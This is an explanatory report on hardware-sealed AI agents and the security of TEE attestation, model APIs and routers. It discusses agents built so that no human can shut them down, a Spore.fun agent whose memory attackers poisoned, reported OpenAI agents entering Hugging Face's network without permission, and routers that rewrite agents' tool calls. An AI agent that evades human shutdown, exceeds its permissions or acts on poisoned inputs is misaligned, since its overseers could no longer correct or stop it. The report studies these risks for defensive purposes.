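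The interviewees' main reason for sealing an agent was to protect its users from its operator. People deposit money with these agents or buy related tokens, and an operator who holds the keys can sell everything and disappear. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust an agent that holds its own private keys because no human can dump its assets. Another said that depositors need assurance that there are no back doors, and that only a TEE could provide it. Some also valued an agent's ability to keep carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it have left.

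The objection is that somebody has to be able to step in when a language model makes a mistake or outsiders manipulate it. The hardware keeps out all operators, including an honest one who has found a bug. On one interviewee's app, agents had already published material that violated the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Another interviewee compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because a kill switch brings back the human control that the design was meant to remove.

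An operator can have the power to stop an agent without the power to act in its name or steal its money. The operators of the agent TEE_HEE could unplug its only machine at any time, but for seven days they could not post as the agent or spend its money. However, if the only copy of a wallet key is inside the enclave, shutting down the machine may leave the money out of everyone's reach. An operator who can stop a trading agent can also choose to do so at a moment that harms its investors.

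Developers can also write the terms of an override into the measured code, so outsiders can read in advance who may intervene, when, and what that person can do. TEE_HEE's seven-day release worked this way. A developer in the interviews described a system in which one key holder, several key holders acting together, or a vote by an organisation's members decides on updates. Another proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. A single key holder can be the dishonest operator users feared, while a group may be too slow to stop an agent that is losing money quickly.

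Intervening becomes harder if the agent can move between machines. Phala and similar networks rent out computers from many owners and accept cryptocurrency, so an agent with money could pay for its own hosting. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) treat independence from human control as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly the infrastructure resists intervention. Hu and colleagues go further in *Trustless Autonomy*, writing that deployers cannot shut down agents on such infrastructure.

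Their own interviews suggest that few agents have reached this point. One developer said that most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or API access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an agent with a wallet still depends on models and servers that their operators can switch off. This was true of TEE_HEE too, since OpenRouter could have closed its account.

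Attestation also can't prove that an agent has shut down for good. An interviewee who works on decentralised cloud hosting said that this is very hard to prove. An attestation document proves that a program is running on some machine, but no document can prove that no other copy is running elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues consider it largely unresolved who is legally liable when an agent causes harm. They say it might be the developer, the owners of the machines or the members of an online organisation that created the agent. One interviewee's team had concluded that it remained legally responsible because it controlled whether the agent kept running. That reasoning creates a poor incentive, because developers could reduce their liability by giving up the ability to shut the agent down.

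Others think that agents nobody can switch off will appear whether or not anyone approves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and considers such systems a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *on the loose* calls them inevitable. It opposes a complete ban, arguing that a ban would push agents that could work lawfully into crime. It proposes instead giving every agent a permanent identifier, so that authorities could freeze the assets of agents that break the law and exclude them from legitimate business.

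These arguments concern agents whose model weights are spread over many providers, which makes them much more independent than TEE_HEE was. Hyperdimensional makes the same distinction for the OpenAI agents that broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face. They acted without permission, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have cut the power.

### What sealed agents have done since

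The best-documented successor to TEE_HEE is Spore.fun, which members of the Phala team launched in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months through its posts and blockchain records, and interviewed two of its developers. Each agent ran in Phala's TEEs, created its own X credentials there, and issued a crypto token to pay for its computing. An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token did not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down.

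The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The agents had done what their code specified, including posting, raising money and reproducing, but the descendants failed in the market. Traders known as snipers watched the public wallets that funded new tokens and bought up the first supply as soon as it appeared, which left each new agent without ordinary buyers. The TEE kept the agents' keys secret, but it could not hide transactions on a public blockchain.

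The project's motto was that "AI must be created only by AI", and its rules allowed people only to watch, but people kept intervening. Hu and Rong describe a hastily written patch that spread a new agent's money over seven possible launches, and another redesign after legitimate users complained. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch, which made the server stop running any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. Because the switch followed a fixed rule, nobody had to decide when to use it, but it responded to a falling price and not to harmful behaviour.

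Attackers also manipulated the agents' memory without breaking into the hardware. The agents stored every reply and mention they received on X and used them in later conversations. According to the same developer, attackers flooded one agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own.

More recent examples come mainly from companies that sell the infrastructure. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises an AI cartoonist that earns money to keep itself running, agents that negotiate deals and make payments, and an anonymous whistleblowing service whose agent runs in a TEE. EigenCloud promises "Zero trust required", but users still have to trust at least the chip vendor and the code inside the TEE.

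### Which code ran, and whether it behaves well

The Spore.fun agent that treated someone else's token as its own was running its intended code on protected hardware, and its memory accurately recorded what people had sent it. Attestation would have succeeded before and after the attack. An agent's code leaves the important decisions to a language model, and nobody can reliably predict those decisions by reading the code.

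How much a proof of code identity reveals about an agent's behaviour depends on whether rules in the code determine that behaviour. If the measured code refuses every payment above $10,000, a reader can find that rule, and attestation shows that it is in force. TEE_HEE's claim to exclusive control could be checked in a similar way, because anyone could read how the program handled its passwords. Attestation can't prove that an agent gives sound financial advice, because no line of code makes that true. Adding Llama Guard to the code only means that another model, with its own error rate, has checked the advice.

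People who build these agents sometimes confuse proof that an agent controls its own accounts with proof that it is honest. Nous Research writes that an AI which cannot prove exclusive ownership of its accounts is just a "sophisticated puppet". That claim is about who controls the agent, not whether it is honest or competent. One person Hu and colleagues interviewed went further and said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Jin and colleagues give a counterexample, a hypothetical financial news agent whose developer can write deception into its private prompts. They state that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

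Evidence about behaviour has to come from observing it, but attestation can link that evidence to a particular program. Jin and colleagues point to attested audits, in which a TEE runs safety tests on a model and users can later confirm that they are talking to the model that passed. This prevents a company from testing one model and selling another. The results still don't cover situations the tests left out, and an agent's private prompts or accumulated memory may create many of those. In ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that Hu and colleagues describe, attestation is only one basis for trusting an agent. The alternatives are feedback from past clients and checks by parties who put up money as security.

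For the invoice agent, the practical course is to put as much as possible into rules the firm can read. The measured code could pay only accounts on a list the firm has approved, and could cap the weekly total. If the model misreads an invoice or acts on a false message, the agent could still pay the wrong supplier on the list. But as long as the host cannot roll back the running total, the firm knows in advance the most it can lose in a week.

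## Hardware attacks and what a forged attestation does

The checks described so far rely on memory encryption to hide a program's data and on the hardware to keep attestation keys from leaking. Since autumn 2025, researchers have defeated both protections on current servers, using small devices costing $50 to $1,000. Others have forged AMD's attestation documents with software alone.

### Why encrypted memory can leak

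Intel and AMD servers encrypt each block of memory with a secret key and the block's address. This encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it, but can see when a value repeats. Suppose the invoice agent stores an invoice's status in one memory block as either "paid" or "unpaid". The observer sees only two ciphertexts there and, after matching one of them to a known payment, can tell the status from then on.

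Secret keys can leak in the same way. To sign a document, a program typically looks up a series of table entries determined by the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matched observed ciphertexts to these entries and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. Careful programmers write such code so that its running time doesn't depend on the key, but that doesn't hide which entries it reads.

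Server memory encryption also lacks a freshness check, so the processor can't tell whether a value is the latest one written. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) point out in *DDRop* that old data still decrypts correctly. This makes the memory rollback described earlier possible.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers was stronger, because its ciphertext changed with every write. It also protected against replay, but it covered at most 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections so that servers could encrypt up to 1 TB.

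### Four attacks on the memory bus

Each of the four attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic | Discards writes |
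| Cost | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $200 |
| Platforms | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Attestation keys from SGX | Access to read and change SGX memory | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestation |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the range of costs for the two DDR4 attacks. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), those attacks affect only third-generation Xeon processors, an older generation that doesn't include the chips most TDX users rent. The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap's method to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to Xeon 6. It also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the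 host's software on those processors, but a device on the memory bus can still read it.

The price matters because operators of TEE networks had often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 study by Lee, Jung and colleagues that inferred a program's activity from the memory addresses it used. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail device from second-hand parts.

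Both DDR5 attacks require control of the server's software as well as physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that a TEE.fail attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an attacker who already controls the server's software and then gets brief access to the machine. Whoever hosts the server routinely meets both conditions, though most thieves would not.

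DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, while theirs runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. On TDX, they switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation documents. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. Their result also settles the disagreement described earlier by showing that TDX does not detect replayed memory when the attacker has a device on the memory bus.

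Intel recommends a memory encryption mode, available since the fifth generation, that checks data for tampering and gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode can't stop TEE.fail, which only reads data. It also can't stop DDRop, because it doesn't check that the data is current and so accepts an old value that was valid when the program wrote it.

### What an attacker can do with a stolen key

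Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a key that Intel certifies for each machine. An enclave written by Intel holds this key and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the attestation documents. Chuang and colleagues extracted the first key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best possible status. They could then certify their own signing key and use it to sign any attestation document on an ordinary computer.

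If the invoice agent runs on TDX, an attacker with such a key can forge its attestation document. The attacker copies the expected measurement from the agent's published build, adds the firm's nonce, and puts their own public key in the report data. The document passes every check described earlier, so the firm encrypts its bank credentials with the attacker's key. Reproducible builds and public logs don't help, because the firm uses them to learn which measurement to expect, and the forged document contains that measurement.

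The attacker still has to get the firm to connect to the wrong computer. A dishonest host can do this easily, because it carries the agent's network traffic. It can extract a key from any vulnerable machine it owns, so it doesn't have to tamper with the one it rents to the firm.

One compromised machine can therefore damage trust in many others. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel machine will accept documents signed with that machine's stolen key, whichever program they name, so users can't tell honest operators' documents from forged ones. Intel can revoke the compromised machine's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

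The damage is greater when machines share secrets. Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps contract data private. All its validators, the computers that run the network, store the same master key in their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did this without forging an attestation document.

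### Why GPU attestation failed too

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode signs its attestation document with its own key. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine document from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without extracting the key.

This worked because a GPU's document doesn't by itself show which computer the GPU is in. The verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as calling the virtual machine the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system. Once the researchers could forge the virtual machine's document, the verifier had no reliable evidence that the GPU was in the computer doing the work.

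Researchers tested this on Dstack, the hosting software that TEE_HEE used. A web interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection, so its operator could have read every prompt. Encrypting the GPU's memory, as newer GPUs do, would not prevent this.

### Whose job is physical security?

The chip vendors say these attacks are outside the protection they promise. Intel did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It points to its own 2021 publication on the limits of its server encryption. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so these machines will stay vulnerable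 as long as they are in use.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors said in advance that they excluded physical attacks. But the Confidential Computing Consortium expects the technology to resist monitoring of the memory bus, which is how WireTap and TEE.fail work, so a customer could reasonably have expected protection. In practice, a TEE on today's servers protects against intruders in the host's software and staff without physical access to the machine, but not against a determined owner.

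Operators reply that the machines belong in vetted data centres. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, answers that the researchers attacked a test copy in a laboratory. In the live system, operators must use approved clouds, and Flashbots checks their network addresses against a list.

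Both accounts can be true, because the attack works on the technology but Flashbots prevents it by deciding who may take part in BuilderNet. That protection depends on the list of approved participants and on the cloud providers' physical security. BuilderNet's users therefore have to trust the people who keep the list and the cloud providers, even though attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

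### Proving where a machine is

An approved list works for a system with one manager. Other users need evidence of where a machine is, which an ordinary attestation document doesn't contain. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting it from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its virtual equivalent. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. The TPM and the TEE each produce a signed record of how the virtual machine started. If the two records match, the verifier concludes that they come from the same machine in the provider's data centre.

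The researchers, most of whom work at Flashbots, built a prototype for TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP currently lacks the registers the method needs. The TPM can also be a weak point, and Flashbots acknowledges that the TEE.fail paper discusses forging TPM documents from Microsoft Azure.

Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, does not use the TPM. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A forger with a stolen key would fail this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and the organisation hasn't certified that processor. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

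AMD can give a cloud company its own key for signing SEV-SNP attestation reports. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry.

A certificate like TEE Anchor's proves only that an organisation has vouched for a processor, so the organisation has to revoke the certificate when it sells the server. Someone may also have extracted the key before the organisation bought the server, a risk that Sakurai leaves to the buyer.

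All these schemes depend on the cloud provider not attacking its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, because a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. That is plausible when a large cloud company is handling a firm's invoices. The assumption is less certain if a government orders the company to cooperate, since the company may have no choice.

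### Agents on anonymous operators' machines

The operators' reply is weakest for the sealed agents described in the previous section, some of which run on networks that rent computers from many owners. Chuang and colleagues note that blockchain projects often let any machine with a valid attestation document join, wherever it is. The owner has physical access to the machine, may be unknown, and has no reputation to lose.

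The owner may also have a strong motive to steal from the agent. The original Spore.fun agent's wallet held more than a hundred times the cost of TEE.fail's equipment. Nobody has reported such a theft, but one might be hard to recognise, because anyone who extracts an agent's wallet key can send the money in a transaction that looks exactly like the agent's own.

TEE_HEE's claim to sole control of its X account now needs a qualification too. Its makers could unplug the machine, so they could presumably have fitted an interposer. The attestation document was good evidence that nobody could take over the account through software alone, but it could not rule out an operator opening the case and attacking the hardware.

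Proof of location solves part of this problem. An anonymous operator who rents a server from a large cloud company can prove which company hosts it without revealing their own identity. An operator with a server at home can't do this, because no trusted organisation will vouch for the machine. A network that requires such proof has to turn home operators away, so it is no longer open to everyone.

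Moving agents into well-known clouds also defeats one purpose of running them in a TEE, since the cloud company can switch them off. Flashbots hopes to eventually open BuilderNet to any machine that is provably in an approved data centre, and it supports research into chips that withstand physical attack. Until such chips exist, users should assume that an anonymous operator with its own hardware can read an agent's keys.

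### Attacks through software alone

A locked data centre doesn't help when the host can attack through software. Most of the examples from 2026 concern AMD's SEV-SNP.

The StackWarp attack lets a malicious host change the stack pointer, a value that tells a program where to find its working data. The attacker's code runs alongside the victim on the same processor core. *StackWarp* (2026) reports that this fully breaks the integrity of the virtual machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature and bypass password checks inside the virtual machine. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the paper's publication in January 2026.

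The Fabricked attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, produced forged attestation documents. The host's firmware helps configure the connections inside the chip. The researchers used that firmware to stop AMD's security processor from setting up the table that SEV-SNP uses to record who owns each memory page, while the processor still reported success. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the attack worked every time and let the host read and change protected memory. AMD has published firmware updates, including some for older generations.

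In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another attack on the same internal connections. The attack again leaves memory protections uninitialised and lets a host forge attestation documents without touching the hardware.

The notable 2026 attack on Intel's TDX was DDRop, which needs a device as well as software. For GPUs, *PAGE404* (2026) studied customers who share one of NVIDIA's GH200 chips through separate partitions. One customer could identify with 94% accuracy which of ten programs another was running. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. The result concerns partitioning, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA's confidential mode is broken. Knowing which program is running also reveals much less than reading its data. An agent's owner can avoid the risk by renting a whole GPU.

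### How a verifier learns that a platform is out of date

A security update protects a remote user only if the user can tell whether the host has installed it. In the first versions of AMD's SEV, the firmware version was just a field in the attestation document. An attacker could load old firmware with a known flaw, steal the signing key and then write any version into that field.

SEV-SNP ties the signing key to the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how each processor starts from a secret root value, numbered 255, and computes a chain of further values:

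seed(i − 1) = Hash(seed(i))

Firmware with version number v receives a signing key derived from seed(v). It can compute the seeds for older versions by repeatedly hashing seed(v), but it can't reverse the hash to obtain newer ones. An attacker who compromises version 10 can therefore sign as version 10 or older, but not as version 11. AMD issues a separate certificate for each version's key, so the verifier learns the version from the certificate.

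The verifier also has to set a minimum version, because an attestation document from an unpatched machine still has a valid signature. For each flaw, AMD publishes the lowest version number that contains the fix. Its notice on StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists microcode version 4E (hexadecimal) for one group of Turin processors. A firm should add this minimum to its key server's policy. Intel's certified keys also depend on the version, and its checking software reports a status such as "UpToDate".

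A machine with a current version number can still be vulnerable to flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed yet and to physical attacks. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, eight months before the public heard of it, and TEE.fail succeeded on a fully updated machine.

On AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, the version number is no longer reliable. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root value, from which an attacker can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD has never released. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD's remedy for that flaw depended on old firmware not being able to compute newer keys, and anyone with the root value can compute them all. The flaw is in startup code that AMD can't change after manufacture. Later generations block this attack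 by checking their firmware more strictly, so a firm that relies on SEV-SNP has good reason to refuse Milan machines.

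## What changes when the agent calls an outside model

When the agent calls an outside model, it sends the invoices to the model provider. The provider can therefore read them without the memory-bus device or firmware flaw that an attacker would need to read them inside the TEE. The provider also returns the text that determines what the agent does next.

### One request, from invoice to payment

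Suppose the firm has checked the invoice agent's attestation document and delivered its keys. The agent now asks the outside model which invoices are due.

1. The measured code builds the prompt. It contains the standing instructions, the text of the invoices, the transcript so far and a list of the tools the model may call, such as one that pays a supplier.
2. The agent opens a TLS connection to the provider's server and checks the server's certificate. Jin and colleagues suggest certificate pinning, in which the code accepts only a certificate or key named in advance.
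3. The agent encrypts the prompt and its API key. The host forwards the encrypted data.
4. The provider's server decrypts the request, checks the API key and passes the prompt to a model.
5. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The server encrypts the reply and sends it back, often while the model is still writing.
6. The agent decrypts the reply and looks for a tool call. If its rules allow the call, it pays the supplier and adds the result to the transcript, which it sends to the provider with the next request.

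Attestation covers the agent's part in this exchange. A firm that has read the measured code knows how the agent builds the prompt, which server it accepts and how it interprets the reply. If the code doesn't pin a certificate, the firm also has to trust the companies that issue certificates for websites, since one of them could certify an impostor.

Steps 4 and 5 run on computers that the agent's measurement doesn't cover. The attestation document can't show who read the prompt there, which model ran, or whether somebody edited the reply before the server encrypted it. TLS doesn't help, because it protects data on its way to the provider and back, and the provider holds the keys at its end. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so the agent has no signature it can use to check that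 a reply is what the model produced.

The agent can put a hash of the reply in its report data, which proves what it received. Web proofs, covered in the next section, can show that a reply came from a particular server. Neither method shows what happened inside the provider's systems. TEE_HEE and proof-of-guardrail also used outside models and had the same limitation.

### What the model provider can do

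The provider's server must decrypt the prompt before an ordinary model can process it. After that, the provider's own rules determine who may see the text and how long it is stored. The agent sends a growing transcript, so the provider also receives search results and the bank's responses.

Providers normally keep some of this data to look for abuse. In 2025, OpenAI kept API prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers could arrange for it to retain nothing. Google kept prompts and replies from its paid Gemini API for 55 days, and Anthropic could keep exchanges for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its rules. All three said they did not train models on paying API customers' data by default. Providers revise these terms often, so a firm has to check the current version and any exceptions in its own contract.

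Courts can override such terms. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement, and the obligation lasted until September.

The owner of the API account may also be able to read the prompts. If the developer opened the account and the provider's website shows past requests, the developer can read the invoices that the TEE was supposed to hide. The firm can avoid this by opening the account itself and giving the API key only to the attested agent.

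**Changing the model.** *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a provider might run something other than the advertised model. It could use a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised copy, whose numbers are stored less precisely to save memory. The provider might do this to increase its profit, or to handle requests when its servers are busy. Either way, the agent's measurement stays the same, and the firm may notice only that the agent misreads more invoices.

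**Altering replies.** A dishonest provider can add a hidden instruction to the prompt or edit the model's answer. Suppose the firm owes one supplier $4,000, and the model correctly returns a tool call to pay it. The provider replaces that call with one that pays another supplier $9,000. The agent decrypts the reply, finds a correctly formed call and pays. The attestation document is still valid because the agent's code worked as the firm expected.

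A provider can direct the agent this way because the reply determines which action the code takes. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that write software. The replies these agents receive may contain file edits or commands for the developer's computer, so someone who alters a reply can change what the computer runs as well as what the developer reads.

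The list of approved accounts and the weekly cap described earlier limit the damage, though the provider could still make the agent pay bills early or skip them. If the firm uses the agent to pay its model provider, the provider is on the approved list.

**Refusing service.** A provider can suspend an account, limit the number of requests or withdraw a model. OpenAI warns that using or reselling its API from unsupported countries may lead to suspension (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Real Money, Fake Models*). If its provider cut it off, the invoice agent would miss payments until someone changed its settings. A sealed agent that nobody can update would stop working unless its code named a second provider. Using that provider would give another company access to the data.

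### When a router sits in between

Many agents reach models through a router, which gives developers one account and one interface for several providers. The agent's TLS connection ends at the router, and the router opens a second connection to the provider. Every prompt, reply and tool result is therefore readable on the router, as Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). Pinning the router's certificate doesn't change this, because the router is the server the agent meant to reach.

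Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen routers used Amazon access keys that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key they had planted. The results show that people already carry out these attacks, but the rates (about 2% for inserted code and 4% for the Amazon keys) don't apply to established companies, because the routers came from the cheap, informal end of the market.

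An honest router can also expose its users if it depends on a compromised supplier. Liu and colleagues found that a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up weakly configured decoys, which received 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted 401 sessions in which the agent could act without asking a person first.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, AEGIS, runs the part of the router that handles prompts and replies inside a TEE. A small program on the agent's side checks the router's measurement before sending any text. The measured code limits the router to a fixed set of servers and passes the request and reply through unchanged. Account management and billing stay outside the TEE, where the operator can run them without seeing the text.

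The trusted part is 851 lines of code and adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. In the researchers' tests, it blocked all four kinds of attack they tried: rewriting tool calls, swapping software packages for malicious ones with similar names, attacking only when a chosen trigger appears, and stealing secrets. They also planted ten faults in the code to see whether users could audit it with AI help. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

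AEGIS assumes that the provider and the model are honest. It removes the router operator's access to the text but doesn't change what the provider can do. The table compares the basic arrangements, assuming that the TEE hardware is sound and that the firm has read the measured code.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who can change the reply | What the firm can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside the attested boundary | Nobody outside the TEE | Nobody outside the TEE | The agent's code and, if the TEE measures them, the model's software and weights |
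| Direct API | Model provider | Model provider | The agent's code, the server it accepts and how it handles the reply |
| API through an ordinary router | Router and model provider | Router and model provider | The agent's code and its connection to the router, but not what the router sends onward |

### Testing which model answered

Users who can't inspect a provider's computers can still test its replies statistically. In the approach Cai and colleagues describe, the auditor assumes that the API produces the same distribution of replies as the advertised model, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The simpler methods they tried failed.

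Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer. Questions about its size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction often made the model claim another name. Benchmarks were too coarse to reliably distinguish a model from its quantised copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Exact comparison would wrongly flag honest services, because their replies never fully matched those from a local copy, even when the researchers told them to choose the most likely token every time.

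Classifiers trained on writing style are good at telling models apart when the models differ a lot. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, such classifiers were about 98% accurate with different models and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models of one series. When Cai and colleagues compared models with their quantised copies, accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

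A more sensitive method compares two collections of replies using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from a trusted copy of the model, y and y′ are replies from the API, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If both sources produce the same distribution, the statistic is zero apart from sampling error. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two collections to see how large the statistic would be by chance.

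A provider can defeat this test by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If it replaces a share q of the replies, the expected MMD² falls to q² times its value under full substitution, so replacing one reply in five leaves only 4% of that value. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with quantised copies of large Llama models, at that rate, the test detected substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. With smaller models, it detected even full substitution less than 20% of the time.

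Log probabilities, the likelihoods that a model assigns to its tokens, gave a stronger signal. To use them, the auditor needs both an API that returns them and a copy of the model's weights for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic's did not return any. The auditor could not run either company's closed models.

Later methods detect smaller amounts of substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for differences in how honest providers run the same model. Its method detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. It also met its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services in the main test. But the paper tests only two model families, and scoring replies locally requires the model's weights.

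Other methods use the official API as the reference, so they also work for closed models. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on the limits of what a model knows. The auditor records the official model's answers, asks the suspect service the same questions, and checks whether the answers disagree more often than chance would explain. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test, run on 16 models from ten families, that also estimates the share of replies that came from a substitute.

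Zhang and colleagues used such comparisons to test shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing their source. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three popular services, with a fingerprint test that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

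These results don't prove deliberate fraud in each case. Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it, and that a service may change models after the test. They also excluded routers such as OpenRouter, which disclose where they send requests.

Substitution can be harder to detect in an agent's long conversations, because a model that takes over partway through sees the original model's earlier text and may continue in its style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests for substitution by giving the official model the same conversation history and comparing its replies with the suspect model's. The method detected 81% of substitutions among closed models and 90 to 100% among models the researchers ran themselves. It needs repeated calls to the official API. According to the paper, a dishonest router could also use these findings to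 hide a substitution, by switching models later in the conversation and leaving the original model's text in the history.

None of these tests can show that an official provider runs the closed model it advertises, because the provider also supplies the reference outputs. An auditor can detect a change by comparing today's replies with last month's, but the earlier replies may also have come from a substitute.

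The tests are also poorly suited to catching a provider that alters a payment. If a provider tampered with one request in 1,000 at random, 300 test requests would have only a 26% chance of including a tampered one. A careful attacker would alter only requests that contain a large invoice, so ordinary test questions would never trigger the attack. Substitution tests protect a customer much better against systematic cheating on quality, which affects many replies, than against a single harmful reply.

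### What the host learns from encrypted traffic

The host can't read the agent's messages to the provider, but it carries them and can record their size and timing. TLS hides a message's content but adds a nearly constant number of bytes, so longer messages are still longer once encrypted. When a server streams its reply a token at a time, the sequence of sizes reflects the lengths of the words. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these sizes to reconstruct 27% of the replies from AI assistants and infer the topic of 53%.

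In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of a prompt. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 12 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged).

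McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they project 100% precision while finding 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations. This projection is fragile because it rests on seeing no false alarms in a small sample, which their figures imply was only about 2,300 unrelated questions per test. A single false alarm would have lowered the projected precision to about 4% at 20% recall. The researchers also advise a conservative reading. The experiment shows that topics leak, but not that mass surveillance would be this accurate.

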